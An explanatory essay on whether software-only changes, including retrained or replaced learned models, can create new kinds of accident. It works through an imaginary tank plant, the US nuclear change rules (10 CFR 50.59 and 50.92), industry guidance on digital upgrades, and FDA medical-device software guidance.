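# Software-only changes and the claim that they cannot cause new kinds of accident

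## Safety cases, accident types and changes to software

Safety engineering is the study of how technical systems can hurt people and how to prevent it. It covers nuclear plants, aircraft, medical devices and road vehicles, where software now gives many of the commands that people, relays and mechanical governors used to give. Manufacturers revise that software far more often than they rebuild the machine around it, and after each revision someone has to decide how much of the earlier safety work is still valid. A common answer is that a change confined to software cannot cause a new kind of accident, because the equipment and operating procedures have stayed the same.

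*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) traces the methods behind such judgements to US aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely chains of failures are, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. NASA had abandoned such calculations early in the Apollo project, when a first one showed an unacceptably low chance of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home. It resumed them after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

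### A tank with two accident types

In a small imaginary plant, a feed pump fills a tank with liquid, a heater warms it and a drain valve lets it out. Software controls all three. One protective device, a wired cut-out, works without the software. It senses the liquid's temperature and disconnects the heater when the liquid gets too hot. Engineers call this an interlock, a device that physically or electrically prevents a dangerous action whatever the software commands. The operator has a one-page procedure. The plant's safety analysis covers two accident types, overflow and overheated liquid.

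### From hazards to accident types

A safety analysis examines what can go wrong in a system, how, how often and with what result. It usually starts from hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to an accident under some conditions in its surroundings. For example, a tank full to the brim is a hazard, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on what the liquid is and who is nearby. Usage varies between industries. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes a hazard, which is any potential source of harm, from a "hazardous situation", which exists once there is exposure to the hazard.

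Analysts find hazards using checklists and experience with similar systems. They list the dangerous elements, ask which events could turn each one into an accident, and judge how bad that accident would be. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise doing this as early in the design as possible, while changes are still cheap.

The next step is to connect hazards to causes. A fault tree works backwards from one undesired event to the faults that could produce it. AND gates join faults that must occur together, and OR gates join faults when any one of them is enough. For the liquid in the tank to overheat, the heater must stay on too long, because of a wrong command or a stuck relay, and the cut-out must also fail.

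A failure-mode table works forwards from component failures to their effects. For each component, the analyst lists the ways it can fail, how likely each failure is, and how it would affect the whole system. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, two amplifiers run in parallel, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. Nine in ten failures leave the other amplifier working, so the chance that a single failure stops the system is about 2 in 10,000, a tenth of the figure from simply adding the two amplifiers' chances of failing.

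A fault tree also supports arithmetic. The smallest combinations of faults that are enough to cause the undesired event are the tree's minimal cut sets, and the overheating tree has two of them: a wrong command with a failed cut-out, and a stuck relay with a failed cut-out. If the faults are rare and independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each set and adds up the results:

P(overheated liquid) ≈ p(wrong command) × p(cut-out fails) + p(stuck relay) × p(cut-out fails)

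Failure records for relays and cut-outs can supply two of these numbers, but the probability of a wrong command is harder to estimate. Software does not wear out; a fault is present from the day someone writes it and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The FDA therefore holds that traditional statistical methods cannot give the probability of a software failure. Where a manufacturer cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, the agency advises judging the risk by the severity of the harm alone.

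Both methods depend heavily on what the analyst thinks to include. Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree contains only the faults that lead to its chosen event and that the analyst judges realistic, not everything that can fail. Failure-mode tables consider faults one at a time and so miss combinations. The handbook also warns that teams may fill in the forms without thinking, a pitfall it finds to some extent in all the forward-working methods.

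A risk model of the Space Shuttle can include tens of thousands of accident sequences, each made up of an initiating event and the success or failure of the systems that should contain it. Nobody can make a separate argument for each one, so analysts group them. An accident type is a class of accidents that a safety analysis treats together, at a stated level of detail. These classes can be very broad. For the Minuteman missile, analysts drew only three fault trees, for inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and what they called fault launch, and Stamatelatos and colleagues report that these gave a complete overview of the system. The tank's types are about as broad, since "overflow" covers a pump that will not stop, a jammed drain valve and a wrong command. A different analyst could have grouped the accidents differently and ended up with more or fewer types.

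### From the analysis to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It turns the trees, tables and lists of hazards from the analysis into a claim that someone else can check. The UK Ministry of Defence uses nearly the same definition in its standard. Its online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), lists the minimum that the evidence should show: that the system meets its safety requirements, or that any shortfall is adequately mitigated; that the requirements come from a thorough analysis and match the system as built; and that the people in key roles were competent for them. The evidence can be test results, analysis, past history or expert judgement.

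*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in which a top claim is divided into smaller ones until each is directly supported by evidence.

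For the tank, the top claim might be that the plant is acceptably safe for heating a particular liquid in a particular building. Claims about overflow and overheated liquid would support it. The claim about overheated liquid would in turn be supported by a claim that the cut-out opens at its set temperature, backed by a bench test. The argument must also claim that overflow and overheated liquid are the only accident types serious and likely enough to need an argument. This claim is easy to leave out, but without it, even a perfect argument about both accident types would show little about the safety of the plant.

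Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the arguments in a safety case hold only while the assumptions and context written into it hold. A new liquid or a new building would require the tank's engineers to revisit the argument. In principle, so would new software, because the evidence came from a plant running the old version. Lee and colleagues observe that in traditional engineering, the justification is largely settled once engineers have validated the system against fixed requirements, and it stays settled until the next design change or round of certification.

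### Kinds of software-only change

A software-only change edits program code, changes settings, retrains model weights or replaces a hosted model, while leaving the equipment and written procedures as they were. Engineers call such changes "patches", "hot fixes" or "tweaks", among other names, but FDA treats them all as design changes.

The most familiar kind of software change is an edit to the code, which can range from a new company logo to a rewritten control algorithm for the motor of an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs to a patient. The size of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect. FDA notes that adding a new logo to every screen may change many modules of the program but is unlikely to affect safety. Maintenance that is not meant to alter the device's function, such as switching to a different compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine instructions),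 can unexpectedly change how the device works if the maker does not control the maintenance properly.

Changing a setting leaves the code the same but gives it a different value to use. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a surgical robot has two sets of position sensors and stops moving when they disagree by more than a set threshold. The maker raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, and its own analysis finds the extra movement at the tip of the instrument acceptable. FDA still concludes that the change needs a new submission, because the threshold is one of the controls that prevent serious harm. The equivalent for the tank would be entering a higher target temperature in the control software.

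Retrained weights and replaced hosted models arise only where part of the software is a learned component.

### Written code and learned components

In written code, a programmer states the rules. For example, a reviewer can read the line that switches a tank's heater off above 60 degrees, and can point to it if the rule is wrong. A learned component is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from written rules.

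Paterson and colleagues set out the commonest way of making one, supervised learning. The developer collects a training set of n examples, each pairing an input with the right answer:

T = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)

The answers are assumed to come from some unknown function f, so that y = f(x). Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, its weights, to find a function h that comes close to f. The adjustments are meant to reduce a "loss", which measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones. The aim is for h to work on inputs outside the training set, but a low loss on the training set does not guarantee that.

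Their worked example is a detector that finds road signs in video from a car. A single high-definition frame holds more than six million values, and no developer could list every scene the camera might meet. The training data therefore take the place of the detailed specification used for ordinary software. Developers use learning because it handles tasks for which nobody knows how to write the rules. But because the detector learns from data, there is no faulty line of code to find when it mistakes a 30 mph sign for a 60 mph one.

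Retraining can change how a learned component behaves without changing its code. The maker runs the training again, perhaps with newer data, and installs the resulting weights, while the code that uses them can stay the same. Suppose the tank's software included a small model that chose when to heat, based on past demand. New weights could alter its choices on any day of the year, and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code would show no difference.

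A hosted model runs on another company's computers, and the application uses it over a network. When the host replaces the model, the application may behave differently even though its owner has changed nothing. Lee and colleagues note that such updates can come without notice, which undermines the usual assumption that the owner can freeze the configuration described in the safety case.

Learned components also differ in whether they keep learning after approval. A frozen model, which regulators often call "locked", keeps the same weights. Other models go on learning in use, and FDA warns that they may come to produce a different output for the same input from the one it originally cleared. A medical regulator then has to choose between authorising only the version it examined and allowing one that adapts. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) call this the "update problem" in *Algorithms on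 Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*. Freezing the weights removes only one source of change. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, a locked algorithm generally gives the same result for the same input, but its performance can still change if the user can move its operating point, the setting that trades missed cases against false alarms.

### What depends on the judgement

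How an engineer classifies a software change can determine whether anyone outside the organisation reviews it beforehand. The clearest case is the US rule for nuclear plants, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the Code of Federal Regulations. It allows the holder of an operating licence to alter the plant without a licence amendment if the change leaves the licence's technical specifications alone and has none of eight listed effects, one of which is creating the possibility of a new type of accident. Any other change needs an amendment before the work goes ahead. If no amendment is needed, the licensee keeps a written evaluation explaining why and sends the regulator a brief description of the change and a summary of the evaluation in a periodic report. For an operating plant, these reports may be up to 24 months apart.

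A medical device maker whose software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness must send FDA a new premarket notification, known as a 510(k), and may not sell the changed device until the agency clears it. Among other things, the maker has to check whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm. If it finds no need for a notification, it records the change and its reasoning and keeps the record on file. An FDA investigator can ask to see the record, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the new software reaches patients.

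## The argument that a software change cannot create a new kind of accident

Suppose the owner of the tank installs a new version of its control software. The pump, heater, valve and cut-out stay the same, and the operator follows the same one-page procedure. The owner might reason that the new version can, at worst, make the tank overflow or overheat. Since the safety analysis already covers both, the owner would conclude that no new kind of accident is possible and that most of the earlier safety work still holds.

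Owners of nuclear plants also often argue that a change cannot start an accident that nobody has analysed, because it does not physically alter the plant or how operators run it. In the United States, two federal rules require owners to address whether a change could start such an accident, and their answers have legal consequences.

### The two nuclear tests

The first test, in section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, decides whether a licensee must ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence amendment before changing a plant. The licensee compares the planned change with the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its analysts have studied. Two of the eight effects that require an amendment involve something new: the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the report, and the possibility that equipment important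 to safety will malfunction with a different result from any in the report.

The answer can affect whether a licensee needs a license amendment. In its replies to public comments on its guidance, the NRC (2020) explains that a request for an amendment leads to an environmental review and an opportunity for a hearing. If the licensee can make the change without an amendment, the agency takes no action, and there is neither a review nor a hearing.

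The rule is stricter about new types of accident than about familiar ones becoming more frequent. When the NRC revised the rule in the Federal Register (1999), it adopted a "minimal increase principle", which lets licensees make an analysed accident slightly more likely without asking first. The industry's main guide to digital changes, *Guideline on Licensing Digital Upgrades* (2002), from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, sets the limit at 10 percent. The rule has no similar allowance for an accident of a different type, so the definition of a different type matters a great deal.

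A draft of the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests and Experiments"* (2020) groups accidents by their effects on the plant, such as raising the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. An accident of a different type is distinct from every accident in the plant's safety analysis report but similar in frequency and significance, and it needs a new analysis rather than a revision of an old one. If a change adds a small high-pressure pipe to an area where the report already covers a break in a larger pipe, the new pipe does not create a new type of accident, because the larger break is worse and so, as engineers say, "bounds" the smaller one.

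The second test applies once a licensee has asked for an amendment. Section 50.92 lets the NRC find that an amendment involves "no significant hazards consideration" if it would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of an analysed accident, create the possibility of "a new or different kind of accident", or significantly reduce a margin of safety. The finding mainly affects timing, by allowing the amendment to take effect before the NRC has held a requested hearing. It does not settle whether the NRC should approve the amendment. NEI notes that the finding is also one of the conditions for skipping an environmental assessment. NEI treats the "new or different kind of accident" question as the same issue as the "different type" question in section 50.59, so a licensee can use much the same argument for both.

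Part 53, the NRC's newer and separate set of licensing rules for commercial nuclear plants, repeats the section 50.92 test almost word for word. Under Executive Order 14300, a presidential order on nuclear regulation, the NRC has also proposed narrowing the definition of construction. In June 2026, the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* carried a notice that further documents would modify Part 50, which contains both tests. Licensees therefore need to check the wording in force when they make a change.

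### How the industry's guidance uses the argument

NEI wrote its 2002 guideline with the Electric Power Research Institute, mainly for plants that were replacing ageing analog controls with digital ones. Most of those projects install new equipment, so they are not software-only changes, but the guideline also covers replacing one digital system with another. NEI allows a licensee to treat such a replacement as like-for-like maintenance, outside section 50.59, if the vendor, hardware, firmware, application software and configuration data are all identical. New software on the same equipment does not meet that condition. NEI also warns that a replacement system may differ from the old one in behaviour, response time and ways of failing.

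The passage closest to the tank owner's argument concerns malfunctions with a different result. The licensee first analyses how the new system could fail. If existing equipment and procedures, with at most minor procedural changes, would provide adequate backup against those failures, NEI considers that there is no new outcome and the licensee does not need an amendment. The licensee must record the basis for this conclusion and any commitments needed to keep the backup working. This argument is more careful than the tank owner's because it requires someone to show that the existing equipment can cope with the ways in which the new system might fail.

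NEI offers a shorter route for the test in section 50.92. It says that upgrading a system that mitigates accidents cannot create a new kind of accident, but that if the system actively controls the plant, the licensee should evaluate how it might fail. The intuition is that a controller for the water supply can start an accident by shutting off the water, whereas an emergency system only responds to one. But an emergency system can also act when nothing is wrong. In a later chapter of the same guideline, NEI advises engineers to look for spurious actions and for failures that could initiate accidents. The shorter route is reliable only if they have done this first.

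NEI also asks licensees to focus on the results of a failure instead of its cause. A digital controller for feedwater, the water that pumps send to a plant's steam generators, may have components that can fail in ways the old ones could not. But if the worst result is a loss of feedwater, and the safety analysis report already covers that, the malfunction does not have a different result. The argument relies heavily on this step because engineers may be able to list what the plant could do after a software failure, even though nobody could list every way a large program might go wrong.

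The NRC agrees with this approach and sets two conditions. The change must not invalidate a basic assumption of the earlier evaluation, such as the assumption that a single failure will not disable redundant equipment. The existing analysis must also still bound the results. If either condition fails, the licensee needs an amendment. Otherwise, the plant can lose some of its safety margin without review. For example, the NRC says section 50.59 allows a change that brings the fuel closer to damage, as long as the conditions already analysed are worse than any the change could cause.

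### Digital failures that the argument can miss

The same industry guidance describes several kinds of failure that are easy to overlook when the equipment seems unchanged.

One kind of change affects the information people rely on. In two of NEI's hypothetical examples, a plant replaces an analog recorder with a digital one. The first digital recorder meets all the old performance requirements, and operators use it as they used the old one, so the licensee needs no further evaluation. The second takes ten readings a second and records their average. It can miss brief spikes that the old recorder would have shown, so NEI treats the change as adverse and calls for a full evaluation. An operator using the second recorder could follow an unchanged procedure correctly and still not see the event it was written for.

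NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020), which updates the 2002 advice, lists averaging among the changes that could have an adverse effect. Another is adding or removing a dead band, a range of input values to which a controller does not respond. An engineer may be able to make either change with a few lines of code or a new setting.

Timing can also change. In another example from the 2002 guideline, a digital system handles the signals that shut down the reactor and those that start its emergency equipment. Garbled communication could overload the processors and slow both functions at once. The safety analysis report does not cover this, so the licensee must ask for an amendment even though both functions still exist.

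The clearest example of a new accident type comes from combining functions. In a worked example by NEI, a plant has two analog systems that control feedwater and a third that controls the valves admitting steam to the main turbine. The owner replaces all three with a single digital controller. The safety analysis report already covers four relevant events:

- a loss of all feedwater
- too much feedwater
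- the steam valves closing, which stops the turbine
- the steam valves opening fully, which draws too much steam

The report treats the two feedwater events and the two turbine events as separate. A fault in the shared controller could cause either feedwater event together with either turbine event, which gives four combinations. None of these combinations is in the report and each would need a new analysis, so NEI concludes that the change creates the possibility of accidents of a different type.

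The pumps, valves and turbine in this example are unchanged, and each can do only what it could before, but they can now go wrong together in new combinations. The example involves a new controller, so it is not a software-only change. But if a plant already had digital controllers on a shared network, its engineers could make one controller depend on another just by editing code, which might make similar combinations possible. Software shared by several redundant channels raises a related concern, because one fault can disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

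### Judging whether a new accident is likely enough to count

A change that could cause an accident nobody has analysed may still pass the test, because the accident counts only if it is about as likely as those already in the safety analysis report. There is no agreed way to calculate this likelihood for software, so the licensee makes what NEI calls a qualitative assessment, based on the design of the system, the quality of the development process and the operating experience of similar products. Strength in one of these areas can make up for weakness in another.

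The assessment classes the likelihood of a shared software failure as either "sufficiently low" or not. "Sufficiently low" means much lower than the likelihood of the single failures that the report covers, and comparable to that of common-cause failures that it leaves out, such as design flaws and maintenance errors. If the likelihood is sufficiently low, the licensee can conclude, without examining the failure's effects, that there is no accident of a different type.

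Two of NEI's examples show how much depends on this judgement. In one, a plant gives each of its two feedwater pumps a new digital controller, both running the same software. The assessment finds the likelihood of failure sufficiently low, so the change does not create a new type of accident. In the other, a plant does the same for two chillers that cool equipment needed to run its emergency pumps. This time the likelihood is not sufficiently low, and the change fails a different one of the eight criteria, which covers the likelihood of malfunctions. Both examples refer to an imaginary design document for the detailed reasons. They show how to use the procedure but give a licensee little help in deciding which outcome is right for its own system.

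NEI does not allow qualitative assessments for replacing the systems that shut down the reactor or start its emergency equipment, or for changing their internal logic. For other systems, the statement that a change creates no new type of accident can mean either that the plant cannot have such an accident or that it could, but the chance is too small to count. The first claim depends on the equipment and the second on the quality of the software, so they need different evidence.

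Licensees have not always made these judgements well. In the conference presentation *New Ways to Address the Potential for CCF*, NRC engineers Rahn and Morton (2018) described four kinds of inspection finding on digital changes that licensees had made under section 50.59. Some licensees had documented their evaluations inadequately. Others had not properly screened a change to see whether it needed a full evaluation. Other evaluations had not adequately addressed whether malfunctions would become more likely or whether they could have a different result.

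Rahn and Morton partly blame the guidance, which did not clearly define how low a likelihood had to be, how to demonstrate it, or which features of a system to examine. They do not say how many findings there were or name any plants, so their list does not show how often licensees got the answer wrong or whether any of the changes was dangerous. But the industry accepts that there was a problem. When NEI extended its advice to research reactors and other non-power facilities, the document it sent to the NRC with *Request for Review and Endorsement of NEI 23-03* (Lane, 2023) acknowledged that licensees had not applied the 2002 guideline consistently or thoroughly.

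The NRC issued clearer advice on qualitative assessments in 2018, and its 2020 draft endorses NEI's updated guidance with some clarifications. Licensees can still choose the 2002 guideline instead, but the draft does not endorse mixing parts of the two.

During the comment period, an anonymous member of the public objected to the new guidance and asked what data the NRC used to decide when the chance of a shared failure was low enough. The commenter also urged the NRC to wait for the results of the investigation into the Boeing 737 crashes, in which an automated system had played a part. The NRC replied that it judges likelihood case by case, that the aviation process dealt with new approvals instead of changes to licensed facilities, and that it periodically inspects how licensees apply section 50.59. The distinction between the two processes is fair, but inspections are a weaker safeguard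 than prior review because an inspector may find a mistake only after the new software is running.

### How the FDA's questions differ

The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes does not ask whether a change creates a new kind of accident. Instead, it takes the maker of a cleared medical device through four main questions:

1. Is the change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
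2. Does it only return the device to the specification that FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm, or require a new or altered control against such a risk?
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device performs its intended clinical function?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the maker probably does not need a new submission, but it still has to check for side effects. If both answers are no, it moves on to the other two questions. If the answer to either of those is yes, it probably does need a new submission.

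The FDA's approach differs most from the nuclear tests on the third question, because the FDA counts a new cause of an existing hazard as a new risk. Suppose a software update for the tank introduces a fault that can leave the heater on. Under the nuclear approach, the fault does not create a new type of accident, because the analysis already covers overheated liquid. Under the FDA's approach, the fault is a new cause, and it would require a submission if the harm could be serious and the existing controls did not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The owner could still argue that the cut-out reduces the risk enough. Both approaches therefore take existing protection into account, but the FDA's makes the new fault harder to overlook.

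The FDA also expects makers to look for unintended consequences. A planned operating system upgrade, for example, may affect device drivers or other code in the device. If the maker decides that a change does not need a submission, routine tests should confirm this, and if a result is unexpected, the maker should go through the questions again. But if the risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the maker has to submit it even when all the tests pass.

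Finally, the maker compares each new version with the device that FDA last cleared, not with its own most recent release. Otherwise, a series of small changes could greatly alter a device even though no single change was large enough to need a submission.

### The argument in four premises

With these tests in view, it is possible to state the tank owner's argument more fully:

1. The equipment determines which harms are possible, and the safety analysis has covered them.
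2. People will intervene as they did before, because their procedures are the same.
3. The change affects only what it was meant to affect.
4. Between reviewed changes, the software behaves as it did when someone approved it.

Therefore, the change does not create a new accident type.

The first premise contains two claims. One is the physical claim that the tank's pump can deliver only so much liquid and its heater only so much heat, whatever the software commands. The other is about what the analysis covers, and it can be false even when the physical claim is true. In the feedwater example, the safety analysis report covered all four events but not their combinations.

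If the first premise were true in its strongest form, the other three would be unnecessary. An analysis that covered everything the equipment could do, under every possible sequence of commands and with no help from people, would still apply to any new version of the software. Real analyses instead rest on the assumptions that some sequences of commands will not occur and that an operator will step in during others, and the argument needs the other three premises to justify those assumptions.

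The second premise matters wherever the analysis relies on a person to notice a problem and act. The tank's analysts might have assumed that the operator would see the level rising and stop the pump by hand. If the new software displays the level differently or gives the operator less time, the operator may not do so, even if the written procedure is unchanged.

The third premise lets engineers limit what they check after a change. If the owner changes only the heating schedule, an engineer would like to check the heater commands and not the pump. Without some reason to think that the change has no effect elsewhere, engineers would have to check every function of the software after every edit.

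The fourth premise is easy to miss because it seems obvious for ordinary code. Both the nuclear and the FDA tests begin when someone proposes a change. If the software's behaviour shifts without anyone changing it, nothing prompts the licensee or manufacturer to apply the test. This gap is more serious when the software contains a learned component.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is narrow. A new version of the tank's software could make overflows a hundred times more frequent without creating a new type of accident. The nuclear rule therefore has separate criteria for the frequency and consequences of accidents, which a licensee must also satisfy.

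### Why engineers find the argument reasonable

One strength of the argument is that it relies on the most that a pump or heater can do, which is often easier to work out than every fault in the program that controls it. It may also be more solid than an argument about how often the code will fail, especially where an interlock works independently of the software, as the tank's cut-out does.

The argument also saves a lot of work. If analysts have already shown that a plant can withstand a loss of feedwater, they do not have to repeat the analysis for every new controller that might cause one. The licensee also avoids having to prepare a license amendment request and wait for approval before making the change. According to NEI, a request needs at least a technical justification, any revisions to the plant's safety analysis report and technical specifications, the hazards determination under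 section 50.92, and a section on environmental considerations. NEI suggests the licensee may also want to include descriptions of the hardware and software, a summary of the testing, and the vendor's operating history.

Requiring more review would not necessarily make plants safer. NEI's 2002 guideline reports that uncertainty about licensing had already led several operators to postpone digital upgrades while their analog equipment was becoming obsolete and spare parts were hard to find. Rahn and Morton point out that digital systems can check themselves continuously, whereas engineers may test older equipment only monthly, quarterly or during refueling shutdowns. A fault in the older equipment could therefore go unnoticed for months while a better replacement awaits approval.

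Medical devices raise a similar problem, particularly when a manufacturer fixes a security weakness. The FDA does not usually require a new submission for a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, so the manufacturer can send the fix to hospitals once it has done its own analysis and testing.

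## What makes an accident new

The tank owner concluded that new software cannot create a new type of accident. Whether that is right depends partly on what "new" means. People use the word in at least five senses, and section 50.59, the US nuclear rule on changes, treats them differently.

### Five meanings of "new"

| Meaning | Example in the tank | When it requires a license amendment |
|---|---|---|
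| A new outcome | The software drains the tank with the heater on, and the dry heater starts a fire | If it is about as likely as the accidents in the safety analysis report |
| A new cause of a known outcome | A coding error keeps the pump running, and the tank overflows | Never on its own |
| A higher likelihood | The tank overflows once a year instead of once in ten years | If the increase is more than minimal |
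| A worse consequence | The tank overflows as often as before, but the liquid is hotter and scalds someone | If the increase is more than minimal |
| A malfunction with a different result | The pump used to stop when the software crashed, and now it keeps running | If it is about as likely as the malfunctions in the report |

Some disagreements about software changes are really about what "new" means, and both sides can be right. An owner who promises no new accidents usually means no new outcomes. An engineer who has just found the coding error may say the same change does introduce a new accident, because nobody had considered that cause.

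A malfunction with a different result is the least familiar of the five, and it concerns what happens when equipment fails, whether or not an accident follows. If the pump keeps running after its software crashes, the operator may stop it by hand before anyone gets hurt. But a safety analysis that assumed a crash stops the pump is now wrong.

Whether a result counts as new also depends on what the analysts chose to include. In a February 2020 draft of its guidance on digital changes, NEI describes a plant that replaces its area radiation monitors with digital ones, all running the same software. The engineers cannot show that a shared failure is sufficiently unlikely. But no safety analysis relies on these monitors, and they still meet their regulatory requirements, so NEI concludes that the change does not create a malfunction with a different result. A separate criterion covers the monitors'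 reliability.

A member of the public objected to the NRC that there was no "different result" only because the safety analysis did not cover the monitors. The commenter said Illinois uses radiation monitors to decide on evacuations during a meltdown. The monitors in NEI's example may not be the ones Illinois uses, but the objection applies to any equipment that people rely on but the safety analysis leaves out.

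### How the level of detail changes the answer

An analyst can make almost any accident seem old or new by choosing how finely to divide accidents into types.

If the tank's analysts had used a single accident type called "release of liquid", it would have covered an overflow, a drain valve left open and liquid boiling over the rim. Apart from the fire, almost no accident the software could cause would have counted as new.

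At the other extreme, they could have treated each sequence of events as a separate type. If the software switches one of its three devices at each step, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 possible sequences of five steps and more than 59,000 of ten. A new version would almost certainly produce some sequence that the old one never had, so almost every change would create a new type. Neither answer would help the owner much in judging whether the change was safe.

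The NRC's approach falls between these extremes. It groups accidents by their effects on the plant, so analysts can find the worst accident in each group and concentrate on it. The NRC notes that safety analysis reports do not discuss the milder ones. An engineer assessing a change therefore needs to know whether an accident is missing from a report because the analysts found it less severe than one they included, or because they never thought of it.

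Accident types are most useful when the same protection works against every accident of that type. If the tank's analysts had combined overheated liquid and an overheated heater into one type called "overheating", they might have assumed that the cut-out protects against both. But the cut-out senses the temperature of the liquid, so it may not react if the heater overheats in an empty tank.

Specialists have also found the boundaries hard to draw. In the NRC meeting transcript *Advisory Committee of Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Controls* (2019), committee member Dennis Bley complained that the clarifications in a draft guide on digital changes "get muddy as can be". NRC staff said at the same meeting that they would soon clarify what counts as an accident of a different type, because of lessons from replacing steam generators at the San Onofre plant in California.

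### When an analysed accident covers a new one

An accident also doesn't count as new if it is bounded, meaning that the analysis already includes a worse accident of the same type. For example, a tank overflow with the pump at full speed bounds one with the pump at half speed.

Bounding can make an alarming change look much less serious. In one of NEI's examples, four valves control feedwater flow. A failure in the old analog controls could close only one, but a software fault in the new digital controls could close all four. The safety analysis already assumes a total loss of feedwater, so it covers this failure.

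Bounding is valid only if the analysed accident is at least as severe as the new one in every way that matters. A slow overflow of nearly boiling liquid releases less than a fast overflow of cold liquid, but could injure someone more badly. The protection against the analysed accident must also work against the milder one. The tank's operator would probably notice a fast overflow immediately, but a slow one could continue all night.

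The assumptions behind the analysis must also still hold. The NRC's June 2020 guide lists several besides the assumption about single failures, including that the reactor protection system and the emergency systems will work. A software change that undermines one of these assumptions can invalidate the analysis even if the event that starts the accident is no worse than before.

The nuclear guidance also uses "bounded" in a looser sense. In another of NEI's examples, a software fault could open all four feedwater valves, although the safety analysis had assumed that only one would open. The engineers repeat the analysis with the larger flow and calculate how close the fuel comes to being blanketed by steam, which would stop it from cooling properly. A higher number is safer, and the minimum acceptable value is 1.30. The result falls from 1.42 to 1.33. The change uses up three-quarters of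 the margin, but NEI concludes that the result is not different because it is still acceptable.

In this example, the new event is worse than the one in the report and counts as bounded only because the result stays within the acceptance limit. The NRC acknowledges that earlier guidance did not mention acceptance limits for this purpose, but now allows the comparison. The licensee must identify every limit that applies and take them from its own safety analysis report or licensing basis, not from the NRC's regulations. Comparing results with these limits is a reasonable way to decide whether the plant is still acceptably safe, but a less convincing way to decide whether anything has changed.

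Bounding can also apply when software combines functions that used to be separate. NEI describes a plant that puts two control systems into one digital controller. One operates valves that let steam bypass the turbine, and the other controls the pressurizer, a vessel that regulates pressure in the reactor's cooling system. A software fault could open all the bypass valves and disable the pressurizer's controls at the same time. But the safety analysis already assumes that all the valves open, and in that accident the pressurizer empties whether or not its controls work, so losing them makes no difference. NEI reached the opposite conclusion about the shared feedwater and turbine controller, because no existing analysis covered its combined failures. Engineers have to work out what each combination would do before they can tell whether an existing analysis bounds it.

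### When redundant channels share a fault

Common-cause failure is a harder case, because it raises the question of how likely an accident must become before it counts as new.

Many plants have two or more redundant protection channels, any one of which can shut the process down. Suppose there are two, and each fails once in every 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is:

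1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that both channels run the same program, and that a fault in it disables both on 1 demand in 10,000. The shared fault is a hundred times more likely to defeat the protection than two independent failures. A third channel would reduce the chance of all the channels failing independently to one in a billion, but if it ran the same program, the shared fault would disable all three just as often.

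A software-only change could create this problem. If the two channels originally ran different programs and an update gave them the same one, they would no longer be independent, even though the equipment and procedures had stayed the same.

Benner and Arndt (2021), in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*, explain why software changed how engineers thought about common-cause failures. Engineers had attributed these failures to environment or manufacturing, and had generally excluded them from design reviews. Software is not physical, so writing the code is the closest thing to manufacturing it, and the maker then copies any mistake into every channel. In the 1990s, NRC staff recommended treating such failures as possible but unlikely, and requiring plants to have a way to cope with them.

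### Is a shared failure a new type of accident?

One answer is that a shared software failure only makes an old accident more likely. A reactor that fails to shut down behaves the same way whether one fault or two disabled its protection. NRC review guidance describes common-cause failure as a concern throughout the agency's history and cites a General Electric report on worries about it in early 1969. The agency's policy also starts from known accidents. A more recent NRC paper explains that an applicant must analyse each shared failure together with each event already in the plant's accident analysis.

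The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the industry, also thinks these failures should not usually count as new. According to its *Guideline for Performing Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Assessments for Digital Upgrades* (2004), a shared digital failure should be much less likely than a random single failure if engineers have evaluated the equipment for safety use. EPRI therefore expects that the possibility of such a failure alone would not normally require a license amendment.

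The other answer is that the failure is new because it breaks an assumption in the safety analysis. In one of NEI's examples, a safety analysis report states that two chillers have no common source of malfunction. The plant then installs new digital controls with identical software on both chillers, so the statement is no longer true. NEI describes this as a previously incredible event becoming credible. An NRC presentation calls identical software in redundant channels a special case of vulnerability to a single failure. Unless the shared failure is sufficiently unlikely, the change creates a malfunction with a different result, even if the accident that follows is familiar.

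The two answers are compatible if one is about outcomes and the other about malfunctions. But a large enough increase in likelihood can make an outcome new for practical purposes. Suppose the analysts left out any event with a chance below 1 in 100,000. They would have ignored the failure of both channels at 1 in 1,000,000, but would have to include it if its chance rose to 1 in 10,000. The outcome was always physically possible, but nobody has analysed it, so it needs the same work as a new accident type.

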